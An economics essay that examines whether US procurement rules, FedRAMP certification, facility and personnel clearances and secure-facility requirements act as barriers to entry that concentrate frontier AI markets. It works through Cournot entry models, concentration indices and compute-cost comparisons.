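# Government Procurement and Security Clearance as Barriers to Entry in Frontier AI Markets

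## What an AI company must pass before it can sell to a government

Governments buy artificial intelligence for the same jobs as private firms, such as drafting, search and programming, and for some that few private firms have, such as sifting intelligence reports. Before selling to a government, a company must comply with procurement rules, pass security reviews and obtain clearances. These entry requirements are meant to protect public money and secret information, but meeting them takes time and money, so they may affect which companies supply the most capable AI, and how many do. The concern is mainly about frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability available, because there are already few of them. Most of the detail here is American because most frontier developers have their headquarters in the United States and the largest disputes have arisen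 there.

To see how the requirements fit together, suppose a forty-person start-up in Virginia has trained its own language model and built an online service that summarizes long reports. A fund in Singapore owns a fifth of its shares and has a seat on its board. The start-up wants to sell first to a civilian department, then to the armed forces, and eventually to intelligence agencies.

### Unclassified sales

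The start-up needs a contract, and most agencies prefer to order through a contract vehicle, a standing agreement with set terms and prices that many government offices can use. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, runs several of these. Its contracting officers check a company's registration, record, finances and prices. The military can also use an other transaction agreement, a contract outside the standard acquisition rules that it often uses to reach commercial firms. No single figure covers the time or expense of getting a contract, because a small direct purchase is very different from a competition for a multi-year agreement. Some prices are very low. Perplexity, which sells an AI search service, offers its government product through GSA's OneGov programme for $0.25 per agency until the end of March 2027, according to the trade publication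 MeriTalk. A sale at that price cannot pay for the reviews that come next, so the seller has to make its money later or from other customers, and a young company may not have the cash to wait.

Because the service runs in the cloud, the start-up must then pass FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies the security of cloud services for federal agencies. The company pays an independent assessor to examine how the service controls access, protects data and responds to intrusions. FedRAMP then decides whether to certify the service, with certifications graded from Class A to Class D. The start-up would probably aim for Class C, which roughly matches the old "moderate" level, because it suits ordinary office software for a whole agency.

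Official figures on the cost of FedRAMP authorization are poor. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, asked agencies and cloud providers what authorization cost them. Their estimates ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, partly because they counted different things, and GAO found little data on actual spending. The best-known figures for how long the process takes come from the Business Software Alliance, a trade group with a stake in the matter. It complained in December 2023 that review of a new product often took 12 to 18 months and approval of a significant change 4 to 12 months. FedRAMP (2025) reprinted the complaint when describing its reforms.

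Waiting for approval of changes may matter more to an AI company than waiting for the initial approval. Frontier developers replace their leading models within months, so if a new model counts as a significant change, federal staff could spend much of its useful life waiting for it.

Under the older path, called Rev5, the start-up would also need an agency willing to sponsor its application. Schellman, a firm that sells compliance assessments, describes this requirement as historically one of the most significant barriers to the federal market. A faster process, FedRAMP 20x, requires no sponsor and opened to Class C applicants on August 31, 2026, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). FedRAMP will close Rev5 to new certifications on June 11, 2027.

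Even a certified service cannot go live at an agency until an official there grants an authorization to operate (ATO), a formal acceptance of the risk of running a given system. *The FedRAMP 2026 Consolidated Rules*, a guide from A-LIGN, another assessment firm, explains that each agency judges the risk to itself even after FedRAMP has judged the service against the programme's requirements. The official can rely on the FedRAMP evidence but must still consider what the agency will put into the system and what would follow from a leak. The start-up's expense is mostly staff time, and part of it recurs with every new agency. To limit the repetition, the rules previewed in FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026) bar an agency from adding its own security requirements unless its head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need. Agencies have not always followed policy, and nine told GAO that they were using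 cloud services without FedRAMP authorization.

### Military and classified work

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, grades cloud systems on its own scale, the Impact Levels (IL). IL2, IL4 and IL5 cover increasingly sensitive unclassified data. IL6 covers secret data, and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes IL7 as a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. The Defense Information Systems Agency reviews a cloud service, and the military office that wants to use it then decides for itself whether to accept the risk.

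Up to IL5, the start-up can build on its FedRAMP evidence. From IL6 upward, it needs a separate copy of the service on an isolated network and cleared people to maintain it, which is the expensive part. The closest official figure for how long authorization takes is for classified computer systems that contractors run themselves, which average 64 days against a limit of 90. William Vaughn of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) gave this figure in March to the government's advisory committee on industrial security, NISPPAC (2026). The 64 days start only after the company has qualified for classified work.

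To qualify for classified contracts, an AI company needs a facility clearance, which is a government finding that the company may have access to classified information. *Roadmap to Getting a Facility Clearance* (Mudd, Johns and Wagner, 2020) advised small firms to think of it as a company clearance, because it depends on who owns and runs the business rather than on the building. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) usually decides whether to grant one. According to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), DCSA covers an estimated 90 to 95 percent of the government's classified contracts and oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities.

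The eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* lists the conditions a start-up must meet. It must exist under US law, be located in the United States or its territories, and have a record of integrity in business. A senior manager, a security officer and an official responsible for insider threats must each hold a personal clearance. The company must also have enough cleared staff to run a security programme.

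The government charges no fee for a facility clearance, but the company must pay to comply with the security rules, as Jones points out in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a contractors' guide of July 2026. For a forty-person firm, that cost is largely salaries. Once DCSA accepts a case, the company has 20 days to submit its governance documents and 45 days to request investigations of its managers. DCSA declines to predict how long the rest will take. Its last published average seems to be the 180 days that Mudd and colleagues gave in June 2020. That is probably too low today for a company seeking Top Secret access, because the three officers need their clearances before the company can have a final one, and Top Secret cases in industry now take longer than 180 days on average. Officers who already hold clearances from earlier jobs would shorten the wait, and DCSA can grant an interim clearance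 at its discretion.

DCSA handles roughly 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and returns 67 percent of them as incomplete, Jones reports. A returned package has not been refused, however. The agency issued 1,132 facility clearances in fiscal 2025, about one for every eleven facilities it already oversaw. Some of those clearances may have gone to established contractors, but the programme is evidently open to applicants.

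The Singapore fund becomes a problem at this stage. DCSA asks whether a company is under foreign ownership, control or influence, and it considers board seats, contracts and other ties as well as shareholdings. If so, the rules in eCFR require DCSA to treat the company as ineligible until adequate safeguards are in place. The fund might have to give up its board seat, or the start-up might have to accept outside directors whom the government approves. In 2020, Mudd and colleagues estimated that this takes about a year. Jane Dinkel, an industry member of NISPPAC, said in March 2026 that one question on the forms, about agreements with foreign persons, takes companies months of internal coordination. This is one of the few steps that is harder for a large firm with thousands of foreign contracts than for the start-up.

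Each engineer who will handle secrets then needs a personnel clearance, a government finding that a person may see classified information. Investigators look into the applicant's finances, criminal record and foreign contacts, and adjudicators weigh the results. With narrow exceptions, only US citizens qualify, which is a difficulty for AI companies because they recruit worldwide. The government pays for the process, but the company pays the engineer's salary in the meantime. ClearanceJobs reported that in September 2026 DCSA put the average time for industry applicants at 243 days for Top Secret and 197 for Secret. Adjudication took more than half of that time, at 126 and 117 days respectively.

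Government-wide figures look better because they leave out the slowest tenth of cases, while the industry figures include every case. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives averages for early 2026 of 148 days for high-risk positions, the category that includes Top Secret, and 85 for moderate-risk ones, against targets of 75 and 40. The underlying data are also unreliable. For the investigation stage of high-risk cases in the following quarter, the council's main report gives 67 days, but its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* gives 60. GAO checked 42 official timeliness statistics and found 36 inaccurate, according to *DCSA Processing Times*, a guide for recruiters.

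Perry Russell-Hunter, who directs the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, told NISPPAC that 98 percent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about four in five workers across the government can also start their jobs on a preliminary check, though this does not in itself give them access to classified information. The threat to a start-up is therefore delay, since it may have to pay an engineer for eight months before that engineer can begin the classified work.

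A company must also handle the most closely held intelligence in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), which is an accredited room or building. An accrediting official from the responsible agency examines its walls, doors, alarms and resistance to eavesdropping. Christopher Stolkey, speaking for industry at NISPPAC, estimated that accreditation takes 12 to 18 months, though his figure was for facilities in general, not SCIFs alone. He also warned that a new government tool for assessing electronic leakage was tending to rate every situation as high-risk, which would force companies to make expensive refits.

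There seems to be no official price for a SCIF, and the cost depends on the room's size and location. The Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces*, a legislative proposal, says building a classified facility takes multiple years and is often "cost-prohibitive" for small companies. Some firms avoid building one by working through another company's cleared systems.

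If the start-up waits for its facility clearance before it seeks accreditation for a room, the two estimates total 18 to 24 months. Foreign-ownership safeguards could add a year. These figures are rough because they rely on a 2020 average and a 2026 complaint, and some of the steps can overlap. Even so, this is a long time for a company that depends on successive funding rounds to wait for any income from secret work.

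### The sponsorship rule

Under the rules in the eCFR, a start-up cannot apply for its own facility clearance (officially an "entity eligibility determination"). A government contracting office or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it, and the government must have a legitimate need for the company to see classified information. A company without classified work may therefore be unable to get the clearance it needs to qualify for such work.

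A company can seek a clearance without having done classified work before, but someone inside the system must want the company for a particular piece of that work. If bidders need access to classified information to compete, a sponsor can start the clearance process during the bidding phase. If they do not, a would-be subcontractor can bid without a clearance, and Jones explains that the main contractor must ask for the process to begin if the subcontractor lacks one.

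Contracting officers with urgent needs often consider only vendors that already have classified access, because they know how long a newcomer will take, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The federation gives no count of such cases and was arguing for a change in the law, but it cites a survey of more than 800 companies, published in January 2024, in which 44 percent ranked access to classified environments as the greatest barrier to working with the government. These are companies' own judgements, but the survey included large corporations as well as small businesses, so the complaint does not come only from firms with an obvious grievance.

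A start-up that relies on a contractor for sponsorship may also face a conflict of interest, which waiting times do not measure. The cleared firm best placed to sponsor it may sell a rival product, or may prefer to keep the start-up as a subcontractor and deal with the government itself.

### Two meanings of "barrier to entry"

Whether these requirements are a barrier to entry depends partly on how the term is defined. Joe Bain, in *Barriers to New Competition* (1956), defined a barrier as whatever allows established firms to hold prices above their lowest average cost over the long run without attracting new competitors. George Stigler, in *The Organization of Industry* (1968), counted only costs that a firm must bear to enter and that established firms do not bear.

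Suppose that agencies will spend $5 million a year on a certain kind of software, net of running costs, and that certification costs each seller $3 million a year. A single seller makes $2 million a year. If a second firm enters and the two split the sales equally, each takes in $2.5 million, pays $3 million for certification and loses $500,000. The second firm therefore stays out, and the first keeps making $2 million a year. Certification is a barrier to entry by Bain's definition but not by Stigler's, because the incumbent pays the same amount a newcomer would. On Stigler's view, the market is just too small for two sellers at that cost.

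Much of the sequence above resembles this example. Established contractors also had to find sponsors, clear their managers and build secure rooms. Stigler's definition applies where the terms of entry have changed. FedRAMP gave 26 companies limited certifications while it was still developing the 20x process, and the final rules demand more assurance than the pilot did, according to MeriTalk. Later applicants therefore bear a cost that the pilot companies did not have when they entered, which is a barrier in Stigler's sense for as long as the difference lasts. But a company that enters without a sponsor in 2026 may spend less than one that went through the old process in 2022.

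The preference for vendors with existing access is harder to classify. Today it disadvantages only newcomers. Many incumbents must once have faced it too, but the earliest suppliers of a new technology may not have, because procurement officers had no cleared rival to prefer.

The two definitions can lead to different policies. Someone who uses Bain's definition will ask whether a requirement keeps sellers out of profitable markets, and may favour cheaper certification or shared facilities even if every firm pays the same. Someone who uses Stigler's will look for unequal treatment and try to remove it. A requirement can be a barrier under both definitions and still be worth keeping for the security it provides.

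### Which market, and how concentrated

Barriers matter here because they can raise market concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales. Concentration depends on which market is meant, and discussions of AI procurement tend to treat frontier models, the cloud hosting they run on, and applications, the finished tools that use them, as one market. Each has government and commercial buyers, and a supplier can be strong with one group and absent from the other.

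In May 2026 the Pentagon said that it had agreements to put AI from eight firms on its IL6 and IL7 networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. These firms sell different things, so the list does not show eight competitors in a single market. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are large cloud hosts, NVIDIA is best known for its chips, and Reflection is a young company that NVIDIA backs. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, told CNBC that the group was a mixture of open-source developers, proprietary model companies and infrastructure companies, Breaking Defense reported. Some of the firms were still settling their contracts, and the department gave no date for the models to become available.

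In late 2026 the main frontier developers in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and Xiaomi are among the leading developers in China. Only three of these nine companies were on the Pentagon's list. The Chinese firms could not realistically meet the American requirements. Anthropic's Claude model had already been on classified networks through the software company Palantir, but Anthropic was not on the list because of a dispute with the administration. The administration had tried to exclude it from government work and had designated it a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security systems.

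The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. In their 2023 merger guidelines, US antitrust agencies classify markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

If five developers had 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5 percent of commercial sales, the index would be 1,225 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 25 = 2,500. If the two smallest could not get clearances and the other three split the classified market in proportion to their commercial sales, their shares there would be 43.75, 31.25 and 25 percent, and the index would be about 3,516.

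That is a large increase, but only in one market. If classified sales make up a twentieth of all sales, the index for the classified and commercial markets combined is about 2,532, barely above where it started. On these numbers, the entry requirements leave the government with fewer suppliers but hardly change concentration in frontier AI as a whole. The effect would spread only if government sales were much more than a twentieth of the total, or if losing them also deprived a developer of something else it needs, such as investment, experience or the trust of private customers.

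## The case that entry requirements will concentrate frontier AI

People who expect entry requirements to concentrate frontier AI think a developer shut out of government work loses more than sales. The economics blogger Dubach makes this argument most directly in *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*. Frontier developers spend heavily without assured profits, and governments can offer them steady income for years at a time. To get that income, a developer needs cleared staff and separate facilities and security procedures. Dubach thinks the first developer to have all of these in place will have "a moat no competitor can cross quickly."

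Other critics share the worry but blame clearances less. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, object that the US military depends on a handful of technology firms whose systems it has limited capacity to oversee. They trace this to decades of outsourcing and to the consolidation of defence contractors. Gertz and Kilcrease (2026), in *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a paper from the Center for a New American Security, find meaningful concentration in AI models and the infrastructure behind them. They fear that one provider could become too big to fail, which would weaken the government's power over it. They list vertical integration and circular financing deals, in which AI companies fund one another's purchases, among the things that could make concentration worse.

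Lyskawa (2026) wrote in Law360 that new Defense Department guidance on buying unbiased AI could deter smaller and nontraditional contractors, because its language is so broad that officials could apply it unevenly. A large contractor can probably handle that uncertainty more easily than a company bidding for its first contract.

None of this establishes that entry requirements reduce the number of firms. For that, the critics can use a standard argument from economics.

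### A model of entry

The argument starts from a model that Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. In the model, several firms sell identical products, and each decides how much to sell while taking the others' quantities as given. The lecture notes *Static Models of Oligopoly* add free entry to the model, and this section follows their derivation.

Suppose agencies buy licences for an AI model. The keenest buyer would pay $1 million for a licence, and if licences were free, agencies would take S of them. S therefore measures the size of the market. With linear demand, the price in millions of dollars is

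p = 1 − X/S,

where X is the total number of licences sold. To keep things simple, assume that serving one more customer costs nothing.

A firm that sells x licences earns x(1 − X/S). If it sells one more, it gains the price of that licence but lowers the price of the x it was already selling by 1/S each. It stops expanding when the gain and the loss are equal:

1 − X/S = x/S.

When n identical firms all do this, X = nx. Solving for x shows that each firm sells S/(n+1) licences at a price of 1/(n+1), so each earns

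S/(n+1)².

Now let F be the fixed cost of entering, which a firm pays however much it sells. New firms keep coming in as long as they can earn more than F. Entry stops when S/(n+1)² = F, so the number of firms is

n = √(S/F) − 1.

Suppose S is 1,600 and F is $16 million. Then n+1 is the square root of 100, or 10, so nine firms enter, and each sells 160 licences at $100,000. If stricter requirements quadruple F to $64 million, n+1 halves to 5. Four firms remain, each selling 320 licences at $200,000. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index rises from 1,111 to 2,500, which makes the market highly concentrated.

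Every firm pays the same fixed cost, F, so this is a barrier only in Bain's sense. The number of firms depends on the ratio of government demand, S, to F, so if demand quadrupled along with F, there would be nine firms again. It also matters how much of a frontier developer's fixed cost comes from certification rather than computing power.

Cournot's assumption about competition is fairly favorable to new entrants. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, describe an earlier result by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz for firms that sell identical products and compete on price. Under those conditions, any fixed cost leaves a single seller, because a second firm would expect a price war that kept it from earning back its fixed cost. Two companies bidding for the same contract may be closer to this case than to Cournot's.

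However, having fewer sellers can sometimes be better. In *Free entry and social inefficiency*, Mankiw and Whinston (1986) used the same linear Cournot market to show that free entry can bring in too many firms. Each new firm pays the fixed cost but takes much of its business from existing sellers, so the duplicate spending adds little output. In their example, seven firms enter, but three would give buyers and sellers the largest total gain. In the licence market with F at $16 million, the best number is four, not nine. Mankiw and Whinston conclude that the government could improve the outcome with an entry tax, such as a licensing fee.

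This is a good reply to anyone who just counts firms, but it is a weaker defense of costly entry requirements. A licensing fee goes to the treasury, which can spend it on something else, whereas compliance uses up staff time and equipment. When F rises from $16 million to $64 million in the example, the total gain to buyers and sellers falls from $648 million to $512 million, before counting any benefit to security. The reply also assumes identical products. Mankiw and Whinston show that the bias can go the other way when products differ, because a new firm adds variety that buyers value but do not fully pay for. Frontier models differ in what they are good at and in the uses their makers permit.

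### Delay, past contracts and switching costs

A firm in the model pays F and starts selling at once. Suppose instead that the start-up in Virginia spends $16 million and then waits 18 months for its facility clearance and secure room before it can sell anything. If its investors want a return of 30 percent a year, it has to earn back $23.7 million. An established company that can raise money at 10 percent would have to earn back only $18.5 million. These rates are illustrative, but a company without revenue usually pays more for capital, and it may not be able to raise the money at all.

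Some older evidence suggests that slow official procedures raise costs. *The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) cites Robert Gerwig's finding that natural gas sold across state lines cost 5 to 6 percent more than gas sold within a state, because of the administrative costs and delays of federal reviews. But this is a cost to buyers, and it is little evidence of whether newcomers suffered more than established sellers. Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for security clearances.

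Past contracts can also give an established supplier an advantage, since federal buyers look at a bidder's record. US procurement law limits this advantage by forbidding evaluators to mark a company down for having no record. But they cannot mark it up either, so it can still lose to a rival with an excellent record.

If agencies gave heavy weight to past contracts, early luck could decide who supplies the government for years. Suppose two equally good firms compete for ten contracts in a row, and each firm's chance of winning is proportional to one plus the number of contracts it has already won. One of the firms would win at least eight of the ten about 55 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent if every award were a coin toss. This example assumes a strong preference for past winners, since the first win doubles a firm's odds on the next contract. There seems to be no good estimate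 of the real preference in AI awards. Contract length also matters. Dubach points to indefinite-delivery contracts, which let an agency keep ordering from its chosen suppliers for five years or more.

Once a model is part of a classified system, the agency also has to pay to replace it, because staff must adapt their software, test the new model and persuade a security official to accept the change. Strict reviews therefore raise the cost of switching suppliers as well as the cost of becoming one. If switching costs $6 million and the new contract lasts three years, a rival with an equally good model must charge $2 million a year less than the current supplier for the agency to break even. Vendor lock-in occurs when switching costs so much that a buyer depends on one supplier.

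Toh and Mullins offer Claude as an example. They cite reports that the armed forces struggled to remove it from critical systems after the administration excluded Anthropic. In October 2026, they wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. This is consistent with lock-in, but a shortage of equally good models could also explain it.

An earlier change of supplier went more smoothly. In 2018, after employee protests, Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to produce battlefield intelligence. Palantir quickly took over the contract. The project was only about a year old, so there was presumably less to replace. Palantir now owns the Maven Smart System, the targeting platform that came out of the project, although Toh and Mullins note that taxpayers funded its development. The platform runs models from several companies,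 so it may be much harder to replace than any one of them. If so, lock-in would concentrate the market for applications more than the market for frontier models. It would also give Palantir some influence over which models the military can use.

### Lobbying for rules that rivals find costlier

Incumbents may also try to change the requirements to suit themselves. Stigler proposed in 1971 that every industry with enough political power will seek to control entry, an idea now known as regulatory capture. He argued that an industry prefers controlling entry to receiving a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms and must then be shared with them.

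One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. He also found that in the early 1930s, US states set looser weight limits for trucks where more farms had trucks, where roads were better, and where railways carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and therefore competed with the railways.

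Stigler's theory has trouble explaining where regulation comes from. ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, observes that industries have opposed new regulation too often for the theory to account for it. The clearance system raises the same problem. AI companies cannot have asked for it, because the US government set it up to protect secrets long before anyone sold language models.

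A milder version by the economist Sam Peltzman fits the case better. As Conversable Economist (2022) summarizes it, even rules that improve health or safety on balance can harm competition, because large firms cope with the costs more easily than small ones. On this view, a well-meant and useful security rule can still favour incumbents.

Small firms also have political influence, and Stigler himself pointed out that it is greater than their sales would give them in a market. When the government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily oil use, while the largest received only 3.8 percent. FedRAMP also dropped the sponsor requirement in its new process, which established suppliers presumably would have wanted to keep.

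Still, an incumbent that could influence the rules would have good reason to try. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares the strategy in its title with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive others out. Predatory pricing loses money now for an uncertain gain later. When a firm raises its rivals' costs, the rivals cut output and the firm can raise its own price immediately, whether or not any of them leaves the market. Salop and Scheffman mention product standards and government regulation among the ways to do this.

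In their model, one dominant firm sets the price and many small rivals follow. A new rule is sure to pay for the dominant firm if

ΔMC / ΔAC > 1 + ε / [(1 − σ)εₛ].

ΔMC is the increase in the rivals' cost of supplying one more unit, and ΔAC is the increase in the dominant firm's own average cost. σ is the dominant firm's market share, ε measures how strongly buyers respond to price, and εₛ measures how strongly rivals respond. Suppose the firm has 60 percent of the market, and a price rise of 1 percent reduces demand by 1 percent and increases the rivals' supply by 2 percent. The right-hand side is then 2.25, so a rule that adds $1,000 to the rivals' cost per licence is profitable for the dominant firm as long as it adds less than about $444 to its own cost per licence.

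Most of the entry requirements for government AI, though, are fixed costs, which do not grow with each licence sold. Hviid and Olczak found that an incumbent can gain from a rule that raises fixed costs, even when the rule costs it as much as its rivals, or more. Take the licence market again, with S at 1,600, and suppose the fixed cost is $150 million. The market supports two firms, which each earn about $178 million and keep $28 million after the fixed cost. If one of them gets the government to adopt a rule that raises the fixed cost to $180 million for each firm, the market can no longer support both. The firm that stays earns $400 million and keeps $220 million, so an extra $30 million in compliance costs has increased its profit by $192 million. It would still gain if its own fixed cost rose to $300 million.

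The strategy works only if the other firm leaves. Hviid and Olczak argue that it would, because a company would not push for the rule unless it planned to stay. That intention would be especially believable from a company that already has its clearances and contracts. However, the model shows only that such lobbying could be profitable. Dubach gives no example of an AI company seeking costlier security rules, so this remains the most speculative part of the case.

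### Compliance costs by firm size

If compliance is mostly a fixed cost, it should take up a larger share of a small firm's spending than of a large one's. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) is the broadest US test of this. It estimates the share of each firm's wage bill spent on compliance by rating how closely each of 19,636 work tasks relates to regulation, then matching the tasks to occupations and wages in a survey of about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. By its most conservative measure, the average share was 1.34 percent.

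Trebbi and colleagues found that the share of a firm's wage bill spent on regulatory compliance rises with size until the firm has about 500 employees and then falls. The smallest firms have the lowest share. For mid-sized firms it is about 47 percent higher than for the smallest firms and 18 percent higher than for the largest. The pattern held when the researchers compared firms within the same industry and state, although it was weaker in manufacturing and utilities.

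They attribute the rise to exemptions, since many rules apply only to firms above a certain size. They looked for signs that inspectors were more lenient with small firms and found none. The fall among larger firms seems to come from specialization. Large firms can assign the work to full-time compliance staff, and the share of compliance spending that goes to these specialists is almost three times as high at firms with 5,000 employees as at firms with 50.

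Regulation does not always hit the smallest firms hardest, because exemptions often protect them. The entry requirements for government AI have few such exemptions. FedRAMP's classes do not depend on a company's size, and neither does the list of officers who need clearances. If a security programme costs $2 million a year, that is $50,000 per employee for a firm of forty and $400 for a firm of five thousand. Without exemptions, being larger should be an advantage at every size, as the critics claim.

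The study also leaves out some of the costs that matter most for entry. Trebbi and colleagues did not separately measure the one-time cost of learning the rules, setting up systems and getting to know the regulators, and they did not count profits lost while waiting. They studied existing firms, so companies deterred by the requirements are not in the data. On entry itself, they cite List and colleagues (2003), who found that air-quality rules greatly reduced openings of new plants in New York State in the 1980s. A factory's pollution permit differs greatly from a facility clearance, but both require a company to satisfy the government before it can earn anything.

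The finding about mid-sized firms suggests that newcomers may find it easier to enter the market than to grow in it. Fortune (2024), reporting on the research, says that exempting small firms helps them at the start but "creates a big hill to climb" when they try to expand. A developer with forty employees might win its first government contract, then need several hundred to serve the armed forces as a whole. It would then be near the size at which Trebbi and colleagues found compliance most expensive, and would be competing with companies large enough to have compliance departments.

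## The case that compute costs matter more and governments can widen entry

Trebbi and colleagues measured compliance costs as a share of wages, but wages are not a frontier developer's main expense. Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, an article on its filing for a stock-market listing. Nearly $10 billion of this went on compute and infrastructure, the chips and data centres that train and run its models, according to *The finances of AI*, a tracker from the research group Epoch AI.

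Sceptics think the cost of compute already keeps almost everyone out of frontier development, that security reviews add little to it, and that a government wanting more suppliers can use its own purchases to attract them. The argument seems to have no advocate as direct as Dubach, but its parts are familiar. For instance, Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, expects economies of scale, network effects and data advantages to push AI markets towards concentration.

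### What compute and compliance cost

The cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016, and by 3.5 each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI research cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI programmes. If that continues, single runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

Developers pay for experiments and failed attempts as well as the final training run. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024, and Anthropic spent $4.1 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI spent $4 billion running its models for customers from August to December 2025, when it took in $6 billion in revenue.

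Developers must also commit to much of this spending years ahead. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Its arrangements with SpaceX alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

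No developer seems to have published what it spends on certification and clearances, so the amount has to be a guess. If a company hired 100 engineers at $500,000 a year each and got no work from them for 243 days, the average wait for a Top Secret clearance in industry, it would cost $33 million. Certification and secure rooms might bring the total to $50 million, which is what Anthropic spent on compute about every half a day in the third quarter.

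### Two illustrative firms

In the free-entry model from the previous section, n + 1 = √(S/F), where n is the number of firms, S the size of the market and F each firm's fixed cost. If compliance adds C to the fixed cost and demand stays the same, n + 1 shrinks to

√(F / (F + C))

of its earlier value.

If compliance adds $50 million to a frontier developer's fixed costs of $2 billion, which is low by the standards above, the ratio is √(2,000/2,050), or 0.988, so n + 1 falls by about 1 percent. The added cost would remove a developer only if it was already within 2.5 percent of failing to cover its fixed costs.

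If a firm that builds an application on somebody else's model has fixed costs of $2 million, and compliance adds another $2 million, the ratio is √(2/4), or 0.707, so n + 1 falls by 29 percent. A market that had room for nine such firms would then have room for six.

Between the two are companies, probably including the start-up in Virginia, that train useful models well behind the frontier. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), a study of Brazil and Mexico, estimates that training such a model would cost $8 million to $14 million on NVIDIA H100 chips. If that were a company's only other fixed cost, $2 million in compliance costs would lower n + 1 by 6 to 11 percent.

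In the model, serving another customer costs nothing. That is plainly wrong for OpenAI, but correcting it does not change the percentages. If each licence costs c million dollars to serve, then n + 1 = (1 − c)√(S/F). A higher c leaves room for fewer firms, but the factor (1 − c) is the same before and after the compliance cost is added, so it cancels out of the percentages.

With the 18-month wait and 30 percent return from the previous section, delay raises what the application firm has to earn back from $4 million to $5.9 million, and n + 1 falls by 42 percent instead of 29. A frontier developer with private customers can keep selling to them while it waits.

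So the burden falls mainly on smaller firms that build on models, not on the companies that train them. Officials could have as many frontier developers to choose from as before, but fewer companies making tools for logistics or intelligence analysis.

The sceptics' 1 percent figure, however, applies only to how many firms train frontier models, not how many sell them to the government. A developer that has trained a model for private customers has already spent the $2 billion, so when it considers government work it only has to compare the cost of compliance with what the government will pay. If that cost rises from $25 million to $50 million, n + 1 in the government market falls by 29 percent, just as it did for the application firms. The entry requirements could therefore reduce the number of government suppliers while hardly affecting the number of frontier developers.

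The $50 million could also be too low, because secret data needs a separate network. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. At the same cost per megawatt, a ten-megawatt data centre for classified work would cost $380 million. That would lower n + 1 by about 8 percent even for the frontier developer.

A developer can avoid most of that by renting capacity on a cloud company's classified network, but the cloud company may be a rival. Anthropic says in its prospectus, quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), that it competes for compute with much richer firms, "many of which develop their own competitive AI models." When the same firms own both the computing power and the classified networks, it is hard to tell whether access to compute or access to those networks is the barrier keeping a newcomer out.

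### Government awards and developers' revenue

Sceptics also argue that governments buy too little frontier AI for their rules to shape the industry. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to help it adopt AI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The $200 million is a ceiling, so the companies may have received much less.

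The ceiling has quickly become small relative to Anthropic's revenue. The table compares the two, using statements collected in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) and filing figures reported by Nolan and in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). For OpenAI, it uses Epoch AI's estimate for late 2025.

| Developer and period | Annual or annualized revenue | Origin of the figure | $200 million as a share |
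|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Company filing | 4.4% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $14 billion | Company statement | 1.4% |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Over $47 billion | Company statement | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $68 billion | Company filing, multiplied by four | 0.3% |
| OpenAI, August to December 2025 | About $14 billion | Outside estimate, scaled up to a year | 1.4% |

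OpenAI's share is probably smaller now, since the estimate is about a year old. AI revenue is harder to isolate for Google and xAI (now part of SpaceX) because both belong to larger businesses.

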